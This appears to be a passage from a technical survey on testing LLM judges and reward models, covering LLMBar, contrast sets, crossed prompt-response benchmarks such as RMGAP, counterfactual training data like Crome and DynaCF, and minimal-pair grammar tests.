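Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, applied the design to LLM judges. They suspected that judges prefer the more polished response even when it doesn't do what the instruction asked. Suppose someone asks for a bakery name and gets two responses, "The Daily Crumb" and a cheerful, neatly formatted list of bakery slogans. The list may be more appealing, but only the name follows the instruction.

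Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 such pairs. A "Natural" set of 100 comes from existing preference data. The other 319 form the "Adversarial" set, which the researchers made in four ways:

- Neighbor (134 pairs): They searched a dataset for an instruction that closely resembled the original one but still asked for something different. A weak language model answered the original instruction, and the worse response was an answer to the similar instruction by a stronger model or a person.
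- GPTInst (92 pairs): GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction, usually by replacing a phrase in the original, and ChatGPT answered it.
- GPTOut (47 pairs): The researchers asked GPT-4 for a response to the original instruction that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad, so this set is small.
- Manual (46 pairs): The researchers wrote these themselves, using ideas from the other three sets.

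They showed candidate pairs to four ChatGPT-based judges, in both orders, and discarded a pair if most of the eight verdicts were correct. They then read the remaining pairs and changed or removed any without a clear right answer. To check the labels, team members who had not built the benchmark judged 80 pairs, two people to a pair. The two judges agreed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 66% agreement between raters in AlpacaFarm, one of the datasets behind the Natural set.

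The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-4 with two different prompts and for two reward models from the AlpacaFarm project. Guessing gives 50%.

| Judge or reward model | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 |
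| Reward model trained on LLM labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 |

Zeng and colleagues also report worse-than-chance results on the Adversarial set for judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon.

The plain prompt asked GPT-4 which response was better, without defining "better". Adding a few rules, such as prioritizing whether a response followed the instruction, raised its average over the four Adversarial subsets from 73.1% to 80.8%. Some of its errors therefore came from an unclear task, not from being unable to tell which response followed the instruction. When GPT-4 was given the same rules but asked to reason before answering, its average was only 76.6%, because its reasoning often favored the more polished response. The best prompt had it write its own criteria and its own answer to the instruction before comparing the two responses.

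The reward model trained on LLM labels chose the wrong response in more than four out of five Neighbor pairs. As with BERT on HANS, errors this consistent must have a cause, but LLMBar doesn't identify it as precisely. The lexical overlap rule is exact enough for a program to apply, and it predicts the wrong answer to every pair, whereas "prefer the more polished response" is too vague to program. In the Neighbor pairs, the worse response usually came from a stronger writer, so it may have been longer, clearer and more accurate as well as better formatted. To find out which of these mattered, researchers would have to change one at a time, as the later benchmark RM-Bench does with style. Judges have sometimes favored responses with no real content, according to the literature review in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026).

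### Examples selected against one model

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to building test sets by selecting examples that a particular model gets wrong. Such examples may measure that model's quirks instead of how well models in general do the task.

Suppose two judges are each right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a researcher keeps only the 200 pairs the first judge got wrong, the first judge scores 0% and the second about 80%, although they are equally accurate on the full set. LLMBar's results for ChatGPT have this problem, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their filter made the test harder for ChatGPT-based judges.

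HANS avoids the problem because its examples come from templates and were not selected using any model's answers. Jia and Liang did select sentences against each system in their main test, but they also measured how much this mattered. When they used a random approved sentence instead of the most damaging one, average F1 across the 16 systems was still only about 47. Sentences selected against one system also lowered the scores of others. For example, those selected against the BiDAF system reduced Match-LSTM's F1 from 71.4 to 32.7.

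A different experiment by Jia and Liang supports the objection. A program searched for any ten-word string, grammatical or not, that would mislead a given system when added to the paragraph. The strings it found for BiDAF reduced that system's F1 to 4.8, but Match-LSTM still scored 58.4 on the same paragraphs. The search had mostly found weaknesses specific to BiDAF, while the readable sentences, which the researchers had designed around a suspected shortcut, exposed one that the systems shared.

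LLMBar's filter is more like the first case, since the researchers designed the pairs around a suspected shortcut before ChatGPT judged them. The reward models in the table weren't used in the filtering and still did worse than chance on most of the subsets. The one trained on LLM labels might have learned errors similar to ChatGPT's, but the one trained on human labels averaged only 38.0% on the Adversarial set. The pairs must therefore capture more than errors specific to ChatGPT, even if they can't be used to compare ChatGPT fairly with other judges.

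### Old failures and newer models

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) warns that researchers often cite the failures of old models as if current models shared them. For example, Jia and Liang's 16 systems all predate BERT, so their results are not evidence about today's language models. The 2023 scores on LLMBar are also too old to be evidence about today's models. The challenge sets can still be useful if someone runs them on newer models.

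Most newer scores are for RewardBench's Chat Hard category, which takes most of its 456 pairs from LLMBar. Papers such as *RightDiff* (2026) still use this category, and reward models have improved a lot on it since the original leader's 76.8. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports 91.4 for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 89.7 for a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters. These scores include the easier Natural pairs, so they are not directly comparable with the Adversarial averages above. LLMBar has also been public since 2023, and developers may have trained on similar pairs, which would make the gains less convincing.

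*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports scores of 76.1 for GPT-4o, 74.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 77.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, all general-purpose language models used as judges. All three date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. Concluding from this 2026 paper that such judges are now well behind reward models on this kind of test would be the mistake Bowman describes.

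LLMBar is still difficult for small judges. Xu, Mohd Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters as judges on about 100,000 judging examples. These judges averaged 56.1% and 55.0% on the four Adversarial subsets. Further training on human preferences, with extra weight on verdicts that seemed unreliable, raised the averages to 65.0% and 70.2%, still below the 73.1% that GPT-4 reached with a plain prompt in 2023. But the same training reduced accuracy on the safety category of RewardBench 2, from 81.4% to 50.4% for the smaller judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for the larger one.

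### One acceptable response in each pair

LLMBar includes open-ended instructions, but only one response in each pair does what the instruction asks. A request for a bakery name could have thousands of good answers, but if one response gives a name and the other gives a list of slogans, a tester can label the pair without deciding which name is best.

Even for the Natural set, Zeng and colleagues discarded or rewrote pairs in which neither response was objectively better, so its 100 pairs are not a fair sample of what people ask chatbots. They also point out that LLMBar leaves out multi-turn conversations and doesn't focus on other qualities such as factual accuracy.

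A larger gap is that no LLMBar pair contains two responses that both follow the instruction. Reward models constantly have to choose between such responses in best-of-N sampling, because most responses from a good policy do what the user asked. A reward model could get every LLMBar pair right and still always choose the longest acceptable response.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had no correct labels, so they checked whether a judge gave the same verdict when they reversed the order of two answers, with ties allowed. On answers from six models of very different ability, the judges with the most consistent verdicts also tended to do best on LLMBar's Adversarial set (a rank correlation of 0.80 across 13 judges). The judges were much less consistent when all the answers came from one capable model. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and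 GPT-5, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of these harder cases.

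## Contrast sets and edited prompts

Unlike HANS and LLMBar, contrast sets don't require a guess about which shortcut a model uses. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the makers of a dataset slightly edit examples from its test set, usually so that the correct label changes. A small edit leaves most of the example's artifacts in place, including any that nobody has noticed. A model that relies on one of them will tend to give the same answer before and after the edit, so when the correct label changes, one of the two answers will be wrong.

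In NLVR2, one of their ten datasets, a model is given two photographs and a sentence and must decide whether the sentence is true. In one example, the sentence correctly describes two chow dogs of similar color and pose, face to face in one image. The editors made this sentence false in three ways, by changing the dogs to cats, two dogs to three, or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". They also made the original sentence false by replacing a photograph.

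### Local decision boundaries and contrast consistency

Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set geometrically. They call the original example x the pivot and assume a function d that measures how far another input x′ is from it. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all inputs within some small distance ε, each paired with its correct label y′:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

"Boundary" here means the inputs near the pivot, together with their labels, rather than a dividing line. A contrast set is any sample of these inputs, usually ones whose labels differ from the pivot's. Because the distance between texts is hard to put into a formula, the researchers let experts judge which edits were small.

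A model is *consistent* on a contrast set if it gets every item right. Contrast consistency is the percentage of sets on which the model is consistent. In the published results, each set includes the original example.

Consistency is a strict measure. If a model is right on 90% of items and its errors are independent, it gets every item right in only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of sets of four. With the same accuracy, its consistency would be 90% if every set were either all right or all wrong, and 60% if no set contained more than one error. A consistency score well below the accuracy is therefore not by itself evidence of a shortcut.

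The table gives results in percent for six of the ten datasets. For each, the researchers used a model then at or near the state of the art.

| Dataset and task | Edited examples per set | Score on originals | Score on edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: sentiment of film reviews | 1 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does a statement support a claim? | 1 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
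| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 4.8 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP: questions about numbers in a passage | 1.5 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2: sentences about two photographs | 2.1 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| UD English: which word a phrase belongs to | 1 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Model scores fell on all ten datasets, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The edited examples were not much harder for people. On four datasets, researchers who had not made the edits answered at least 100 originals and an edited version of each. Their scores fell by at most 6.8 points, and by 0.4 on IMDb, where the model's score fell by 9.6.

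The grammar results are the clearest sign of a shortcut. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". If the parser's errors on the two versions were independent, it would get both right in about 0.647 × 0.460 ≈ 30% of sets. It got both right in only 17.3%, so when it was right on one version, it was more likely than usual to be wrong on the other. A parser that tended to attach the phrase to the same word, largely regardless of what the phrase said, would produce this pattern, and Gardner and colleagues explain the result the same way. The same parser scored 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark.

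BoolQ has the opposite pattern. If the model's errors were independent and every set were of average size, its consistency would be roughly 17%, but it was 59%. The errors must have clustered in certain sets, perhaps because some passages were difficult.

For most of the datasets, one edit took an expert one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits took between 17 and 50 hours. The researchers advise against checking a model's answers while editing because, as Bowman and Dahl argue, the examples would come to reflect that model's quirks. They also warn that contrast sets can only reveal failures. An editor can't cover every input near a pivot, so a model that passes may still have the wrong boundary elsewhere.

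### Two similar prompts, each with its own response

A reward model gives a score instead of a label, so a tester can't edit an example until the label changes. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adapts contrast sets by varying the prompt. Each item in its benchmark, Contrast Instructions, has two similar prompts, I^A and I^B, and a preferred response to each, r^A and r^B. For example, one prompt asks for the three primary colors in *subtractive* color models, and its response names cyan, magenta and yellow. The other asks about *additive* models, and its response names red, green and blue.

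They measure consistency in two ways. In both formulas, R is the reward model's score, N is the number of items, and 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Response consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[R(I^A, r^A) > R(I^A, r^B)]

Instruction consistency = (1/N) Σ 1[R(I^A, r^A) > R(I^B, r^A)]

Response consistency keeps the prompt fixed and checks whether the prompt's own response scores higher than the other response. Instruction consistency keeps the response fixed and checks whether it scores higher with its own prompt than with the other prompt. Both count single comparisons, whereas contrast consistency requires a whole set to be right.

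Contrast Instructions pairs similar prompts from existing datasets, without any editing by experts. Shen and colleagues took four datasets, for question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing, and used a language model called SimCSE to turn each prompt into a vector. They kept pairs of prompts whose vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The lower limit keeps the prompts alike, and the upper limit is meant to exclude prompts with the same meaning, which could share a response.

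They then trained reward models from LLaMA-7B, a language model Meta released in 2023, on ordinary preference pairs from the same four datasets. The results, averaged over the datasets, were close to guessing:

| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaMA-7B, one reward model per dataset | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, one reward model for all four | 53.0 | 48.8 |
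| People | 82.8 | 81.7 |

On the ordinary test pairs from those datasets, the separate reward models had an average accuracy of 75.6%. Their training probably explains the difference. Both responses in an ordinary preference pair are attempts at the same prompt, so learning to check whether a response belongs to the prompt rarely helps a model predict the label. Response consistency on the summarization data was only 47.7%, even though the topics could be far apart. One item pairs an article about a woman left homeless by a storm with one about a couple who had lost hope of having children.

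Three of the paper's authors produced the human scores by judging 100 randomly chosen items and taking a majority vote. With 100 items, chance alone could move a score of 82.8 by about seven points in either direction. The judges also knew what the benchmark was for. Neither problem is nearly enough to explain a gap of about 30 points, but the human scores suggest that about a sixth of the items have no clear answer or are labeled with the wrong one.

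### What a scorer that ignores the prompt would get

Partial-input tests remove the prompt, but the tester then doesn't know how well a careful grader could do without it. Pairing each of two prompts with each of two responses gives an exact baseline for performance without the prompt.

Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and gives the cyan response 1.4 and the red response 0.9. Its ranking is correct for the subtractive prompt and incorrect for the additive one. Swapping the scores would reverse this, so exactly one of the two comparisons is correct unless the scores are equal. A scorer that ignores the prompt therefore gets exactly 50% on response consistency when the tester includes both directions, even if one response is far longer, politer or better written. The formula above uses only one direction per item, so such a scorer would get about 50% as long as nothing systematic determined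 which prompt was called A.

The same holds for a reward model that scores the prompt and the response separately, so that R(I, r) = f(I) + g(r). When two responses to the same prompt are compared, f(I) cancels out, leaving only the difference in g(r), which doesn't depend on the prompt.

Instruction consistency can distinguish these two kinds of reward model. A model that never uses the prompt gets 0%, because it gives a response the same score under both prompts and the formula requires a strictly higher score. A model that scores the prompt separately gets 50% over both directions. The LLaMA-7B result of 49.4% therefore rules out a reward model that ignores prompts completely. This result would be expected if the scores changed with the prompt for reasons that had little to do with whether the response answered it.

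Testing both directions would also have changed some of the results on LLMBar. In its Neighbor pairs, the worse response usually comes from a stronger writer, so a reward model that ignored the instruction and favored good writing would do much worse than guessing. If the researchers had also scored both responses under the instruction the stronger writer was answering, the same preference would have led to correct choices, and overall accuracy would have moved towards 50%.

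### A policy trained with a more consistent reward model

Shen and colleagues also trained a reward model on additional examples in the Contrast Instructions format. Its response consistency rose to 64.2% and its instruction consistency to 62.9%. They call the comparison unfair because this model had been trained on the test's format. More surprisingly, its accuracy on ordinary preference pairs rose by only one point, from 75.6% to 76.6%, so an ordinary test set would hardly have shown the improvement.

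To test whether consistency mattered in use, they trained two policies from LLaMA-7B on Stack Exchange questions, one with the standard reward model and one with the more consistent one. People rated answers to 500 questions. The average usefulness rating was 50.9% with the standard reward model and 57.8% with the more consistent one, a statistically significant difference. Relevance was about 92% with both, and factuality was 49.1% and 50.0%, respectively. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the more consistent reward model raised the policy's score from 3.44 to 3.89 on single questions and from 2.39 to 3.18 on longer conversations.

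This evidence is encouraging but thin. The comparison has only one policy per reward model, and two reinforcement learning runs can differ even with the same reward model. It is also unclear what the paper compared, because the main text says the better reward model was fine-tuned on contrast examples, while an appendix says it used a different technique that replaces words in the training responses with synonyms. The models are old and weak by now, so their near-chance scores are not evidence about current reward models.

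### Prompts written to fit the responses

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) crosses prompts and responses for newer models. Contrast Instructions finds prompts that already have different responses, while RMGAP starts with four responses to one request and writes a new prompt to suit each.

Zhou and Li began with requests from existing benchmarks for chat, writing, reasoning and safety. For each request, they chose four style profiles, defined on five-level scales of formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structural coherence. Any two profiles for the same request differ by a total of at least 8 steps out of a possible 20. Seven language models wrote the responses. They then gave a language model all four responses together, and it wrote a prompt for each one describing a situation in which that response would be the best of the four.

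In one example, the original prompt asked for a definition of armed robbery. A terse, highly formal response was paired with a prompt from someone who needs a precise definition for legal documents. A casual, wordy response was paired with a prompt from someone who has to explain the crime to teenagers at a community safety workshop. Language models also paraphrased every prompt twice. The finished benchmark has 1,097 items, each with four responses and 12 prompts.

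Zhou and Li report three scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the response written for a prompt beats one of the other three responses. Best-of-N accuracy is the share of prompts for which that response beats all three. Ranking consistency is the share of cases in which the four responses keep the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt.

A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the responses identically every time, so it would get exactly 50% on pairwise accuracy, 25% on best-of-N accuracy and 100% on ranking consistency. A high consistency score is therefore informative only if accuracy is also high. The table shows results for the best reward model and two large language models used as judges in two ways.

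| Reward model or judge | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four responses | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-235B, grading each response from 1 to 10 | 58.1 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, grading each response from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |

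All of these models did better than a model that ignored the prompt would, but none reached 50% on best-of-N accuracy. Zhou and Li emphasize how far this is below pairwise accuracy. As with contrast consistency, some of that gap is expected because a model has to win every comparison. A reward model that won 70% of its comparisons independently would win all three only 34% of the time. The best model scored 49%, so its errors cluster on certain prompts.

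The low scores of the judges that graded from 1 to 10 may be partly due to the scale. With only ten grades, two responses often get the same one, and the formula counts a tie as a loss. Llama-3.1-8B, using this scale, had a pairwise accuracy of 30.0%, well below random guessing, which is hard to explain without many ties.

The judges that ranked all four responses at once rarely produced the same ranking for all three phrasings. Zhou and Li attribute this to sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. But they shuffled the responses to even out any position bias, and a judge that was affected by the order of the responses would look inconsistent even if it handled the three phrasings equally well.

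The main weakness of RMGAP is that language models produced nearly all of it. One model wrote each prompt after reading the responses, so the "right" response is the one that the model wrote the prompt to fit. Two other models checked the results, and a third settled their disagreements. Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% of the items by hand, but they report no human score. The best reward model picks the wrong response for half the prompts, and without a human score we can't tell how many of these choices a careful person would also have made. Zhou and Li acknowledge that the text may lack the variety of human writing and that the reward models could rank differently on prompts and responses written by people.

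### A right answer without an ideal response

Despite these weaknesses, crossing prompts and responses solves a problem that limited the earlier tests. A request for a metaphor about time has no correct answer, but a tester can ask for one metaphor for a eulogy and another for a six-year-old's birthday card, then find a suitable metaphor for each. The tester only has to be sure that each metaphor suits its own prompt better than the other metaphor would, without deciding which is better overall or whether a better one exists.

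That is enough for a correct answer, even for requests where LLMBar's test of whether a response follows the instruction would be too crude. It also balances every feature of the responses that is unrelated to the prompt. In RMGAP, for instance, the tersest responses average 528 tokens and the wordiest 1,117, but a reward model that always chose the longest response would be right for one prompt in four, the same as guessing.

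But as with LLMBar, a reward model can pass such a test and still be biased. Suppose it adds 1 point if a response suits the prompt and 0.6 points if it is long. A short, suitable response gets 1.0 and a long, unsuitable one gets 0.6, so the reward model ranks every crossed comparison correctly. But when both responses suit the prompt and only one is long, it always scores the long one higher.

The method also depends on the prompts differing enough. If the two metaphors would suit either occasion equally well, there is no correct answer to restore. A similarity threshold can't guarantee that the prompts differ enough, and the human scores on Contrast Instructions suggest that it sometimes fails.

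### Training on edited examples

If edited examples expose a shortcut, a developer might hope to remove it by training on them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried this in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, before Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets. They paid crowd workers to edit film reviews to reverse their sentiment without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Other workers edited premises and hypotheses from SNLI to fit a new label. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data.

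A feature that the edit leaves unchanged appears with both labels, so it no longer predicts either. For example, if a review and its edited version both mention that the film is horror, a classifier can't learn from this pair that horror films get bad reviews.

Kaushik and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,707 original reviews. It classified 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones. After training on both kinds, it got 81.7% of the original and 92.0% of the edited reviews right. When trained only on original reviews, BERT lost much less accuracy on the edited ones. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only classifier was 69% accurate when trained on unedited data but did little better than guessing when trained on the combined data, apparently because the artifacts were now much less useful for predicting the label.

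These tests favor the method because the same procedure produced the edited training examples and the edited test examples, as was the case when McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on HANS-like pairs. Adding edited examples also enlarges the training set, which can help regardless of what the examples are.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) controlled for the size of the training set. They trained RoBERTa separately on three sets: 1,700 original SNLI examples, the same examples plus edited versions for a total of 8,300, and 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. They then tested it on MultiNLI instead of SNLI. Adding the edited examples gave better results than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than training on 8,300 ordinary ones. If editing an example takes about as long as writing a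 new one, as Huang and colleagues assume, there is no obvious reason to collect edits instead of new examples.

Huang and colleagues tested RoBERTa on a version of MultiNLI in which every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true", a phrase that contains a negation but doesn't affect the label. RoBERTa did worse after training with the edited examples than after training on the 1,700 originals alone. The researchers suspect that the edits strengthened the existing link between negation and contradiction.

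The edited examples were also more repetitive. The set containing them had 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. A classifier can learn from such edits only about the features that the workers happened to change. If most of the edits replace "worst" with "best", a classifier can learn those two words and ignore complaints about the plot. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) examined the same doubts about the method.

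Larger edits may avoid some of this repetition. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model reverse the sentiment of film reviews and let it change much more of the text than a minimal edit would. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. Small edits seem better suited to testing than to training, because a test should keep everything else the same, while training requires variety. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited examples for evaluation.

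### Crome and DynaCF

Developers of reward models have adopted the idea, using language models or programs to make the edits, which is much cheaper. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Crome. A language model first lists the qualities that should matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites the answer to be better or worse in one of these qualities. The original and the rewrite go into the training data as a pair, with the better version labeled as chosen.

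Rewriting an answer to change one quality often changes others too. A clearer answer may also be longer, for instance, and the reward model could learn to reward length. Crome therefore reuses pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. RRM uses the same kind of tie, with the same drawback. Finally, Crome keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

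Srivastava and colleagues report gains over standard baselines of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench, up to 13.2% in safety, and up to 7.2% in reasoning. They also report better results in best-of-N sampling, including on GSM8K. The RewardBench gains are more promising than the SNLI results because RewardBench did not come from Crome's editing procedure. But these figures are best cases, and the gains could come from the edits or from having more training data, an ambiguity that Huang and colleagues removed for SNLI. To show that the edits themselves help, Crome would have to beat a reward model trained on an equal number of additional ordinary pairs.

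*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) avoids that ambiguity because it adds no preference pairs and uses edited responses only to weight each existing pair. Its edits are also the opposite of those in a contrast set. They change the formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases of the chosen response but are meant to preserve its content, so the score should stay about the same. *reWordBench* uses paraphrases in a similar way, but trains on them directly.

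During training, DynaCF computes the margin of each pair, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. It then computes the margin again with each edited version of the chosen response. The pair's sensitivity s is the average change in the margin, plus a penalty for edits that make the rejected response win. The weight of the pair in the training loss is:

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

Suppose the original margin is 0.8 and two edits change it to 0.5 and −0.1. The changes are 0.3 and 0.9, an average of 0.6. The second edit also reverses the preference. If the penalty for that were 0.1, s would be 0.7, and the pair would count for only 0.3 of its normal weight. A pair whose margin barely changed after the edits would keep nearly all of its weight.

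Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 on the same preference data with and without these weights. One of their tests, RM-Bench, checks whether a reward model can detect small errors regardless of style. Its hard pairs are those where style is most misleading. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
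| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 69.0 | 41.3 | 83.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 73.1 | 50.0 | 85.5 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 72.2 | 49.8 | 86.9 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 74.2 | 54.4 | 87.5 | 68.0 |

The weights helped most where style was most misleading, as expected if they reduce reliance on style. Even so, the smaller model only rose from below chance to 50% on the hard pairs, and the larger one gained just 0.1 points on RewardBench 2.

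When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training. Accuracy rose steadily as they updated the weights more often. An untrained reward model has not learned any shortcuts yet, so the way its scores change after the edits is a poor guide to which pairs will cause trouble later. The result also makes it unlikely that the gain came merely from giving some pairs less weight.

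The formula uses the raw change in the margin, which is a weakness because reward scores have no fixed scale. If all of a reward model's scores doubled, its preferences would stay the same, but every change in the margin would double and the weights would fall. DynaCF also edits only the chosen responses, using fixed rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may sometimes remove useful information, in which case the score *should* change and the method would wrongly reduce the weight of a good example.

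## Minimal pairs, from grammar tests to RM-Bench

A minimal pair consists of two inputs that differ in one controlled respect and that a good model should score differently. Linguists use such pairs to study grammar, asking speakers whether "The cats annoy Tim" or "The cats annoys Tim" sounds right. NLP researchers began giving language models the same choice, and the format suits reward models, since they also score one text against another. But changing only one thing is harder in a response of several hundred words than in a short sentence.

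### The keys to the cabinet

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the noun just before the verb, "cabinet", is singular. A model that made each verb agree with the most recent noun would write "is". *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) used sentences like this to check for that shortcut. The paper uses the term "attractor" for a noun like "cabinet" that comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number.

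They took about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM, a neural network that processes text one word at a time, to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural from the words before it. It was wrong only 0.83% of the time. A partial-input baseline that was given only the common nouns was wrong 4.2% of the time, so most sentences evidently don't require any grammar. The two models differed much more when the last noun before the verb was an attractor, with error rates of about 6% for the full network and 46.4% for the noun-only baseline. With four attractors, the full network's error rate rose to 17.6% and the baseline's to as much as 84%.

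That network had been trained on the same task it was tested on. Researchers can give the same test to an ordinary language model, which learns only to predict the next word, without extra training by comparing the probabilities it gives to "is" and "are". The language model that Linzen and colleagues trained did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. An ordinary test set would barely have shown this failure, because only 0.25% of the Wikipedia cases have three or more attractors, according to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018).

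By 2019, however, BERT was almost perfect on the same task, even with several attractors, according to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

### BLiMP

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) extended the method to much more of English grammar in *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. It has 67 sets, which they call paradigms, of 1,000 pairs each. Each paradigm tests one contrast, such as:

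- "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself"
- "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over"
- "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?"

A program generated the pairs by filling templates written by linguists with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000. To score a sentence, the tester adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the language model gives to each word after the words before it:

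score(sentence) = Σ log p(word i | words before i)

The model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

This score depends on more than grammar. Every extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so longer sentences tend to score lower, and rare words lower the score too. Warstadt and colleagues therefore made the two sentences in each pair equal in length and let them differ by at most one vocabulary item. The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in a pair are equally odd, so the oddness doesn't affect the comparison.

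GPT-2, the best model tested, got 81.5% of the pairs right. Individual crowd workers agreed with the intended answer 88.6% of the time, and their majority vote agreed with it 96.4% of the time. GPT-2 was nearly perfect on reflexive pronouns such as "themselves" (99.6%) but much weaker on questions like the one about the bikes (70.6%). GPT-2 dates from 2019, so these scores are out of date.

### Choosing between sentences and writing them

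In *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) tested whether a language model that prefers the right sentence in a pair would also write the right sentence, using systems that translate English into German. They chose two errors that these systems almost never make. One is replacing a noun with the vague word "Ding" ("thing"), and the other is using the genitive case after prepositions that take the dative, which some German speakers do to sound correct. They also tested two errors that the systems do make, dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

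For each error, they took correct German translations by people and made a faulty copy of each. They then had four commercial systems translate the same English sentences and made faulty copies of those translations too. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a system preferred the correct version. The small system had learned from the large system's translations, a process called distillation.

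| Error | Large system, human text | Large system, machine text | Small system, human text | Small system, machine text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun (implausible) | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive (implausible) | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Missing "un-" | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Missing clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

The small system hardly ever uses the wrong genitive in its own translations, but someone who saw only the human-written pairs might conclude that it does so in about one sentence in eleven. With machine-written pairs, this overestimate almost disappears.

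Vamvas and Sennrich attribute this to the distance between the test sentences and what the system would write. They measured that distance by subtracting the score a system gives its preferred test sentence from the score it gives its own translation, using log scores averaged over the words so that length doesn't matter. For the small system, the distance was 2.5 to 2.8 on human-written text and 0.7 to 1.1 on machine-written text. The system had learned almost entirely from machine translations, so its ranking of two human-written sentences poorly predicted its behavior.

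The machine-written sets may also be easier. The researchers dropped machine translations that they could not check automatically against the human ones, which cut the genitive set from 3,404 pairs to 635. They acknowledge that this probably removed some unusual cases. But easier sentences wouldn't explain why the human-written pairs suggested errors that the systems don't make.

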